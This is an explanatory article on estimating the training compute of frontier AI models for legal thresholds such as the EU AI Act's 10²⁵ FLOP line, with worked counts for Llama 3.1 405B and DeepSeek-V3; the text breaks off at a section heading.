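# Estimating the training compute of a frontier AI model while it is still being trained

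## What training compute is and why laws count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single multiplication or addition. Training the largest models takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which thousands of specialized chips perform over weeks or months.

Developers have long used this figure to plan their work, and laws now use it too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York have set their thresholds at 10²⁶. The EU expects developers to give notice before they cross its threshold, so they need a defensible estimate while the model is still in training.

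### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output is a probability for each token that might come next. Before training, the parameters are random, and so are the predictions.

Training improves the predictions by repeating one cycle. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of text through the model to predict the next token at each position. It then compares these predictions with the tokens that follow in the text and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how far off the predictions were. In the backward pass, it works backward through the model to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Finally, it shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and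 starts the next batch. A large run processes trillions of tokens this way.

Developers train a model in stages, starting with pre-training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss at this stage measures how well the raw model compresses text, and that researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be when pre-training ends. Post-training covers everything after that. It usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers (rollouts), a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Kaplan writes that models learn to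 solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants during post-training.

Between stages, the developer saves a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint, and the next stage starts from it. A released model may therefore result from a series of runs over many months. Its cumulative training compute is the total compute used in all the stages that count under a given rule.

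### The count from the model's design

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) is the closest thing to an official manual for estimating that sum. The Commission, the EU's executive, is the only body that can enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, and the guidelines explain how it interprets them. They do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. The annex lets developers use any method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%, and it describes two.

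One is the architecture count, which starts from the design of the model and the amount of data. Its formula follows from the arithmetic inside a single layer. A layer takes in a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and produces each output as a weighted sum:

yᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + …

The weights w are the parameters. For each token, the forward pass performs 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition.

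The backward pass costs twice as much because it has two sets of sums to compute. Let gᵢ stand for the rate at which the loss changes as the output yᵢ changes. To find out how to adjust the weight wᵢⱼ, the program multiplies gᵢ by xⱼ and adds the product to a running total for the batch, which makes 2 operations. It also has to work out how the loss depends on the input xⱼ, because that input was the output of the layer before, and the earlier layer's weights need adjusting too. For this it multiplies wᵢⱼ by gᵢ and adds the products up, another 2 operations per weight. The backward pass therefore comes to 4 operations per parameter per token, and the full cycle to 6. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

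C ≈ 6 × N × D

The Commission writes P for the number of parameters and N for the number of chips. When a finished model generates text, there is no backward pass, so the compute drops to about 2 operations per parameter per token.

The annex works through eight real models without naming them. Model A is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

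Model C has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but its total is higher, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. D is the number of tokens processed, so a repeated token counts each time it is processed. Model G's training set held only 61 billion tokens, but its developer went through it 164 times, so the Commission uses about 10 trillion for D.

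The formula is an approximation that assumes a dense model, one in which every parameter is used for every token. It also leaves out the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. This computation grows with the context, the stretch of text the model handles at once. For a standard design, it adds a fraction of roughly n/(12d) to the formula's figure, where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. If the context is as long as the model is wide, the formula misses about 8%. If it is ten times as long, the missing part is more than 80% of the formula's figure. The European Commission's footnote compares n/12 with the number of parameters, a test that any modern language model easily passes. A developer training on very long documents should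 instead compare the context length with the width before relying on the factor of 6.

### The count from the hardware

The hardware count needs no knowledge of the model at all:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilization is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. It is always well short of 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. If the cluster mixes types of chip, the peak speed is an average weighted by the number of each type.

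Model H in the annex is a language model with a billion parameters. Its developer reported 370,000 hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. That is 1.33 billion chip-seconds, or 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations at peak speed. The Commission assumes a utilization of 50%, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

That 50% is a guess, and the total is proportional to it, so at 35% the total would be 4.6 × 10²³. There is also reason to doubt the result, because the architecture count would give the same total only if the model had trained on about 108 trillion tokens (6.5 × 10²³ divided by 6 and by a billion parameters), three times as many as any other language model in the annex. Either the chips ran far below half speed or many of the reported hours were spent on something other than passing text through a billion-parameter model. The annex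 does not discuss the discrepancy. This case is extreme, but the two counts can disagree even for a run with good public records.

### Why legislators chose compute

Regulators want to know how capable a model is and how much harm it could do. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and by then the developer may be days from releasing it. Compute can be estimated much earlier, because the developer chooses or at least plans every term in the two formulas before training starts, including the number of parameters, the number of chips and the weeks booked on them.

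In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study that the EU commissioned, Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla give four reasons for using compute. Compute correlates with capability. A developer can estimate it before development and know it before deployment. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so a high enough threshold applies to rich companies and not to small ones. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which had assembled a pool of 15 outside experts to advise on the AI Act. The pool also commented on the guidelines before the Commission issued them. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and the researchers acknowledge that much of their guidance rests on limited data and on informal conversations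 with employees of AI companies.

The European Commission could not draw up a precise list of the abilities that make a model "general-purpose", and it wanted a test that small developers could apply cheaply. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one number, so the Commission can set one threshold instead of two. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and may replace it.

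Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a database of AI models, has directly measured how imperfectly compute tracks capability. Many developers no longer publish enough detail for either formula, so Epoch AI estimates their models' compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Errors of that size are tolerable for sorting models by order of magnitude, as thresholds spaced ten or a hundred times apart do, but not for deciding whether a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is less dangerous than one at 1.1 × 10²⁵.

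The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. Epoch AI had to leave older, less efficient models out of its calibration because better algorithms now get more capability from the same compute. It did not apply the method to "reasoning" models, which use extra compute to work through a problem after the user asks a question. Erben and colleagues see the same trend, and add that training on data generated by other models has further weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. They still regard compute as the best proxy available before deployment, but advise using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time rather than treating it as a fixed level of capability.

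On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave new evidence for the drift. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that, according to McCandlish, most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. Even so, some of the world's best models have been trained with less compute than the threshold American states set to cover them.

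McCandlish did not conclude that governments should stop counting compute. Anthropic supported California's law, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. It has also asked regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. The proposal deserves some weight because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals and therefore expects a lower threshold to cover more of its own models.

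Other developers have been less enthusiastic about the approach. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Forum accepts the figure as a useful stand-in "for now" but would prefer thresholds based on capabilities. Most of the brief recommends what developers should count, and several of the recommendations would lower the total or reduce reporting. For example, the Forum would exclude abandoned versions of a model. If several variants of one model exceeded a threshold, it would have the developer report only the best of them in a given period, such as six months.

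In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) criticize those recommendations for counting too little. They say the forum represents industry interests and argue that narrow counting lets developers hide much of their work. They would count nearly everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, except openly available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Stephen Casper is at MIT and Luke Bailey is at Stanford. Tim Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI and funds the other two's fellowships. The three thank Erben and Heim for feedback, so their paper is not wholly independent of the study for the Joint Research Centre.

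This disagreement is possible because the laws set a compute threshold but say little about what counts toward it. The AI Act's fullest explanation is in one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. It says that cumulative compute covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and it names pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training data produced by an AI model. Any further detail has to come from documents like these four.

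### The thresholds and the models above them

The last column of the table shows how long a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, running at the 50% utilization that the Commission assumes, would take to reach each of the three most important figures.

| Training compute above | Where | Effect | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU | Commission normally treats the model as a general-purpose AI model if it can generate language, or images or video from text | Under 6 hours |
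| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU | Law presumes systemic risk | 23 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California, New York | Model falls under the state's frontier-AI law | Nearly 8 months |

The lowest figure comes from the guidelines, not the Act. The European Commission chose it as typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, and it is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. Developers of general-purpose models must provide documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though some of these requirements are relaxed for open-source releases.

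The Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold. A developer whose model exceeds it must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The developer can challenge the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

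California's law, known as SB 53, is more rigid in this respect. Its definition of a frontier model includes a requirement that the model be trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", as quoted in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The law applies to anyone who has trained or begun training such a model, but most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same figure of 10²⁶ for New York. Illinois also has a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Where compute alone decides whether a model is covered, a capable model trained with less than the threshold is not covered. McCandlish said an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already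 fallen outside the rules for that reason.

Models above each threshold are hard to count because the leading laboratories generally keep their compute secret. The most recent detailed list for the EU's upper threshold is Epoch AI's, which names 33 publicly known models at 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. The list ends in mid-2025, so the number of models above the threshold must be higher today. Epoch AI also counts all variants of one base model as a single entry, so a regulator who counted each release separately would get a larger number.

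Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number of models above the lowest threshold at 324 or more in May 2025. It identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model known to have passed the highest, 10²⁶. It projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment, assuming that the compute of the largest runs keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that outsiders have overestimated the compute used by at least one leading developer, so the actual number may lie toward the bottom of that range.

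The growth is less in doubt at 10²⁵. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI had found 33 by mid-2025, already more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues think a threshold should single out.

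## Llama 3.1 405B: one training run counted two ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. It is far from the frontier now. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it 169th of 248 models on a scale that combines many benchmarks, down from second of 67 at its release. It is still a good example because Meta published the model's design, training token count and hours of chip time.

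Those figures give a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on the method and the assumed utilization. All of these totals are well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the choice of method makes no legal difference here. For a run a quarter as large, the estimates would range from just under the threshold to well over it.

### The architecture count

Meta's Llama Team reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the model is dense and that pre-training used 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula needs nothing else:

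6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same total, which it set as a budget before choosing the model's size. The team trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each and extrapolated from the results to decide how to divide the budget between parameters and data. The extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The team chose 405 billion parameters because small changes in the balance hardly affect performance at this scale.

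With attention, which the formula leaves out, Erben and colleagues put the total at 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% higher. The correction given earlier, n/(12d), explains where the 7% comes from. The model's width d is 16,384. For most of the run the context n was 8,192 tokens, half the width, so attention added 1/24, or about 4%. Near the end, Meta lengthened the context in six stages to 131,072 tokens so that the model could handle long documents. That is eight times the width, and attention then adds 67%. This stage used about 800 billion tokens, 5% of the total:

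0.95 × 4.2% + 0.05 × 67% ≈ 7%

The long documents made up a twentieth of the data but account for nearly half of the correction.

Even the corrected figure is uncertain by a few percent. It is calculated as if Meta had trained on all 800 billion tokens at the full context length, which overstates the compute used in the intermediate stages. On the other hand, one passage of the paper describes the long-context stage as following the 15.6 trillion tokens. If the 800 billion were in addition to those, the total would be about 4.3 × 10²⁵.

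Conventions for counting attention also differ. In a guide to benchmarking chips on this model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% above the formula's figure, whereas the correction n/(12d) adds only 4%. NVIDIA probably counts all pairs of tokens. The correction leaves out about half of them, because a token attends only to the tokens before it, and including them doubles the correction.

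### The hardware count

Meta's model card, a data sheet issued with the model, lists 30.84 million hours of H100 chip time for the 405B model. The card's headline figure of 39.3 million hours also covers two smaller models, so using it for the 405B model alone would overstate the total by 27%.

The 30.84 million hours are 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. (The peak is for 16-bit numbers, the format Meta used; it is twice as high for 8-bit numbers.) How many they actually performed depends on utilization, for which Meta reports values between 38% and 43%.

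| Method | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, with attention | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time at 38% utilization (measured on the longest texts, 16,384 chips) | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time at 41% (measured on ordinary texts, 16,384 chips) | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time at 43% (measured on ordinary texts, 8,192 chips) | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time at 50% (the Commission's assumption in its examples) | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
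| Chip time at peak speed | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

The European Commission assumes 50% utilization in its worked examples, which would give a total 45% above the formula's. It uses 50% when it has nothing better, and asks developers for the utilization they achieved or expect. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the hours has to guess the utilization, and 50% would have been a reasonable guess. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. With Meta's chip time, that range gives totals from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of three.

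The last row shows why it matters how a source defines the hardware method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* describes it as chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak operations and does not mention utilization. Taken literally, that description would put Llama 3.1 405B above California's threshold of 10²⁶. The figure is useful as an upper limit, since a developer whose chips could not have reached a threshold even at peak speed doesn't need to calculate any further.

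### What utilization measures

Meta's percentages are "model FLOP utilization", which developers calculate from the speed of training:

utilization = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (chips × peak speed)

The operations per token come from the model's design, as in the architecture count, so nobody has to record what the chips did. For example, Meta reports about 400 trillion operations a second per chip in the 16,384-chip configuration, roughly 41% of the peak. At that rate, the cluster would process a batch of 16 million tokens about every 6.5 seconds.

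This definition has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to use one count to check the other. Put the formula for utilization into the hardware count, and the number of chips and the peak speed cancel:

chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization = seconds × tokens per second × operations per token

The right-hand side is tokens multiplied by operations per token, which is the architecture count. If a developer measures model FLOP utilization over the whole run and multiplies it by the hours of the whole run, the two counts must agree. Their agreement confirms the arithmetic, but it is not evidence that the developer reported the number of parameters or tokens correctly. To check those numbers, a regulator would need a utilization figure obtained some other way, or records of chip time and power use from someone other than the developer.

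The two counts for Llama differ by about 11% if utilization was 41% and the architecture count includes attention. So Meta's utilization percentages and GPU-hours must cover different things.

### Interruptions and restarts

The most likely explanation is time lost to interruptions. The chips in a large run work in step, so a single chip failure can stop the whole job. In one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, an average of one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for instance to update firmware, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. After a failure, training resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats any steps taken since. Software handled nearly all the interruptions automatically, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

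Meta says that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. Speeds measured during training leave out the rest of that time, but the chips are still occupied and their hours may still be counted. The published speeds are consistent with this explanation. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip for the ordinary texts and 380 trillion for the longest ones, the run needed about 28.4 million chip-hours of uninterrupted work, or 92% of the 30.84 million hours on the model card. Averaged over all the hours on the card, utilization would have been about 37%, which gives a hardware count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations.

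The fit is good but not conclusive, because the card does not make clear whether the hours include downtime or whether they cover only pre-training. According to a fuller copy of the card in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, Meta also ran fine-tuning and evaluation on its production clusters. Fine-tuning would not have added much, though. Erben and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning stage for Tülu 405B, a model of the same size from the research institute Ai2, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the pre-training compute.

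The effect of the failures is also somewhat uncertain. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures lowered Llama's utilization by only 1%. If that is right, most of the missing 8% was due to other things, such as planned maintenance, starting jobs up and saving checkpoints.

Interruptions affect the architecture count much less than the hardware count. As long as the token counter returns to its value at the last checkpoint after an interruption, it counts only the steps that led to the final parameters. The hardware count has no equivalent reset, so its hours and utilization must cover the same period. A developer can use either the utilization during active training with the hours of active training, or the average utilization including stoppages with the total hours.

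A single measurement of utilization is also unreliable because utilization varies during the run. Meta saw speed vary by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat, and one slow chip can hold back thousands of others. Changing the configuration had a larger effect. Meta attributes the drop in utilization from 43% to 41% to spreading a batch of the same size over twice as many chips, which left each group of chips with less work per step. A figure from the first weeks, on half the cluster, would have been too high for the rest of the run.

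### Recomputation

Some of the operations a chip performs are repeats. The backward pass needs the numbers that went into each layer during the forward pass, so the chips have to store these numbers, called activations, until the backward pass reaches that layer. In a large model, activations can take up more memory than the chips have, so the developer can discard some and calculate them again when needed. This is called recomputation, activation checkpointing or gradient checkpointing, and is unrelated to the saved copies of a model that are also called checkpoints.

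Recomputing everything means running the forward pass twice, which adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6. The chips do a third more work without making the trained model more capable.

For this reason there are two definitions of utilization. Model FLOP utilization counts only the operations that the forward and backward passes require, while hardware FLOP utilization counts every operation the chips execute, including repeated ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* credits the first measure to Chowdhery and colleagues, the Google team behind PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022. For PaLM, the team reported about 46% by the first measure and 58% by the second, which includes recomputation. The chips were therefore performing about a quarter more operations than the model needed, equivalent to repeating roughly three-quarters of the forward pass.

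A developer who put 58% into the hardware formula would overstate PaLM's training compute by the same quarter. The mistake is easy to make because a monitoring tool that reads the chips' counters cannot distinguish repeated calculations from new ones. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving recomputation out, reasoning that it only saves memory. The European Commission makes including it optional, and a developer whose total stays below the threshold even with the repeats has no reason to separate them.

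Recomputation probably explains none of the gap for Llama. Meta saved enough memory in other ways to train without it on sequences of 8,192 tokens, which made up about 95% of the data. Even if the long-context stage used recomputation, Meta's percentages exclude it by definition.

### How far the counts differ for other models

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough to use both. On average the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. For Llama 3.1 405B, the ratio is 1.45 with an assumed utilization of 50%, which is close to that average, and 1.19 with the measured utilization of 41%.

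The ratios average 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If each ratio is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, none can be below 1, so a spread this wide means that some pairs differ by more than a factor of two. Yet the study also cites earlier research in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two. The choice of method is a modest source of error for a typical model, but it could determine which side of a threshold an unusual model falls on.

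Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is √1.4, or about 1.18, times the lower one, and it is the same factor below the higher one. It favours neither method. (An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead. At a ratio of 1.4 the two means differ by just over 1%, so the inconsistency hardly matters.)

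For Llama, the geometric mean of 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ is about 4.6 × 10²⁵. That is 12% above the architecture count with attention, which is probably the best single estimate. With the measured utilization of 41%, the mean drops to 4.1 × 10²⁵, almost the same as that count. Averaging makes sense when there is no way to tell which estimate is better, but when one uses logged tokens and the other a guessed utilization, the average keeps half of the guess's error on a log scale.

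Reporting both figures could still expose gross misstatements. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as evidence of a breach only if it were implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. This test would not catch a developer that reported half its actual compute.

### Which count to prefer

Erben and colleagues would choose the hardware count if regulation had to rely on one method, because it is simple and works for any training procedure. They illustrate the second point with AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind trained in 2017 by having it play against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. A formula based only on the training passes would have missed more than 99% of the compute, but a record of chip time would have included it. They also cite confidentiality,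 since developers guard a model's design and the size of its dataset more closely than the number of chips.

The study acknowledges that chip records have drawbacks. They cannot show how much compute each technique used, which matters if a law counts some techniques and not others. They also cannot separate two programs sharing a chip, and they omit work done on other companies' hardware, such as when a developer pays to generate data with a rival's model.

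The Frontier Model Forum instead calls the formula "more precise and often preferable", though it considers both methods valid. It sees the hardware method as a way to make a first assessment and decide which models need a closer look.

For a run like Llama's, the Forum has the better argument about precision. The number of parameters is exact, the developer logs the tokens, and the main omission, attention, can be corrected in one line. The hardware count depends on an uncertain utilization figure, and if the developer derives that figure from the formula, the hardware count adds no information. The Forum's argument weakens as training moves away from one long pass through a dataset, because each new procedure needs its own formula and the developer has to remember to include it.

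The two positions also suit different users. Member companies of the Forum can look up their own token counts, but a regulator has to take those counts on trust. Chip time is the part of the record it has some hope of checking with a third party.

### How much error is acceptable

The Forum, the study and the Commission each name a percentage, 5%, 20% and 30% respectively, but they apply it to different things.

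The Forum's 5% allowance is for simplifications in the formula, and it applies to their combined effect on the total. One such simplification is ignoring normalization, the computation that keeps the numbers inside the model on a similar scale. Another is treating the table in which the model looks up each token's starting numbers like the rest of the parameters. For Llama, this table holds 128,000 × 16,384, or about 2.1 billion, parameters. The formula counts 6 operations per token for each of them, although a lookup involves almost no arithmetic, and this overstates the total by about 0.5%. Leaving out attention would have changed the total by only 4% at a context of 8,192 tokens, but the long-context stage raises that to 7%. The simple formula therefore does not quite meet the Forum's standard for Llama 3.1 405B.

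The 20% in the study by Erben and colleagues is an allowance for minor activities. If several small techniques together use less than a fifth of the total compute, the developer need not track each in detail unless the regulator asks. They rounded this figure up from the 18% difference between each estimate and the geometric mean, reasoning that there is little point in tracking items smaller than the measurement error. For a model just below a threshold, though, a fifth of the total could determine whether it crosses.

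The European Commission's 30% covers error from all causes, and it is the only one of the three percentages that appears in a regulator's guidance. The Commission measures it against the figure the developer reports, so a reported total of R is acceptable if the true total is between 0.7R and 1.3R. A developer may therefore overstate the true total by up to 43% but understate it by no more than 23%. If the true total for Llama is 4.06 × 10²⁵, any reported figure from 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 5.8 × 10²⁵ would be acceptable. Every row of the table above except the last falls within that range.

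However, an estimate within the margin must also reflect the developer's "best judgement", so a company that had measured 41% could not honestly report a total based on 50%. The Commission also expects developers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. The margin matters most near the threshold, where a model with a true total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ could have an acceptable estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁴.

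### What the logs hold on any given day

A developer can make either count while the run is still going. Training software normally logs its progress, and NVIDIA's scripts for Llama 3.1 record the time taken by every training step. A sample line from the company's guide, written after 50 steps, gives the loss, the step number, the number of text sequences processed (12,600) and the duration of the latest step (12.80 seconds). Each sequence has 8,192 tokens, so the model had processed about 103 million tokens. The formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for those tokens, or 2.7 × 10²⁰ with NVIDIA's allowance for attention.

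Estimating compute from tokens processed is safer than estimating it from the number of steps, because the batch size can change during training. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens, moved to 8 million early on and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. Multiplying the total number of steps by the final batch size would overstate the tokens processed by about 2.87 trillion, or 18%.

On any day of a run, the developer should be able to find the following:

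| Input | Where it is | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, width and number of layers | Model configuration, fixed before the start | Architecture count |
| Tokens processed so far | Training log, updated at every step | Architecture count |
| Context length in each stage | Training configuration | Attention correction |
| Chips in use and hours, including stoppages | Records of the system that assigns jobs to the cluster | Hardware count |
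| Number format and the chip's peak speed for it | Training configuration and manufacturer's data sheet | Hardware count |
| Duration of each step | Training log | Utilization |
| Restarts and the checkpoint used for each | Job records | Matching hours to utilization |

For the hardware count, the developer needs averages over the cluster for each stage, and logs from individual chips add little. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators accept such averages, since a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour and nobody could usefully review a separate log for every chip. The number of tokens still to be processed has to come from the training plan, which the developer may change during the run.

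## DeepSeek-V3: sparse models and low-precision arithmetic

In December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, on which it later built the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than Llama, and DeepSeek trained it on almost as much text. But training V3 took less than a tenth as much compute as training Llama, because the model uses only 37 billion of those parameters to process each token.

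The chips also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, whereas Meta had used 16-bit ones. This doesn't affect the architecture count, but it can double the hardware count if the developer pairs a utilization figure with the wrong peak speed.

### How a mixture-of-experts model divides the work

In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward network follows attention and processes each token separately. A dense model such as Llama sends every token through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

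According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of V3's 61 layers work this way. Each has 256 experts to choose from, plus a shared expert that processes every token. The layer stores a list of 7,168 numbers for each of these 256 experts, the same length as the list that represents the token. It multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the products to get a score. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score, to the output of the shared expert.

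The parameter counts follow from this design. An expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, about 44 million parameters. All the experts together have

58 layers × 257 experts × 44 million ≈ 656 billion parameters

but a single token uses only

58 layers × 9 experts × 44 million ≈ 23 billion parameters

The other 14.5 billion parameters, most of them in attention, work on every token. That brings the active parameters to about 37 billion.

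An expert uses no compute on a token that skips it. It produces no output in the forward pass, and the backward pass computes no gradients for it because the loss on that token does not depend on its weights. Skipped experts are still trained on other tokens. A full batch contains about 63 million tokens, and DeepSeek keeps the load even by making overloaded experts slightly less likely to be selected next.

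Every token goes to the same number of experts, so the choice of experts doesn't affect the compute count. Some mixture-of-experts models drop tokens when an expert is full, which makes the formula slightly overstate their compute, but V3 dropped none. Scoring the experts for each token uses about 100 million parameters, 0.3% of the active total, and the Frontier Model Forum lists this step among those a developer may ignore.

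### Active or total parameters

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the formula gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and with total parameters

6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The first figure is a third of the EU's threshold and the second is six times the threshold.

The second figure is wrong because most of the operations included in it never took place. A developer could still arrive at it by taking one line of the European Commission's guidelines literally, since they define P in the formula as the total number of parameters. The Commission offers this formula only for "some dense" language models, in which all parameters are active. For other models, the annex gives a more general rule, which is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Under that rule, the parameter count to use for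 DeepSeek-V3 is 37 billion, although the Commission does not say this explicitly for sparse models. Erben and colleagues explicitly say to count only active parameters.

They treat a finer kind of sparsity the same way. Some Nvidia chips can skip half the weights in each small group if those weights are zero. A developer using this feature would count only the non-zero weights, and the hardware count would have to use the chip's peak speed for that sparsity pattern.

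Counting active parameters is right for a threshold defined in operations, but it makes the threshold a poorer guide to capability. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better than every other open model, including Llama 3.1 405B, and about as well as the leading closed models of the time. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts V3's training compute at 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama. So the EU presumes that Llama poses a systemic risk, while V3, which did at least as well on those tests, falls well below the threshold.

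The 250 billion figure is 13% more than the formula's 222 billion (6 × 37 billion), mainly because it includes attention. The correction n/(12d) predicts only a 5% increase for V3's context of 4,096 tokens and width of 7,168. It assumes that the vectors used in attention are as long as the model's width, but in V3 they are nearly three times as long. With the larger figure, pre-training comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For an unusual design, a developer should calculate attention compute from the actual dimensions instead of using this correction.

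### Chip time and the choice of peak speed

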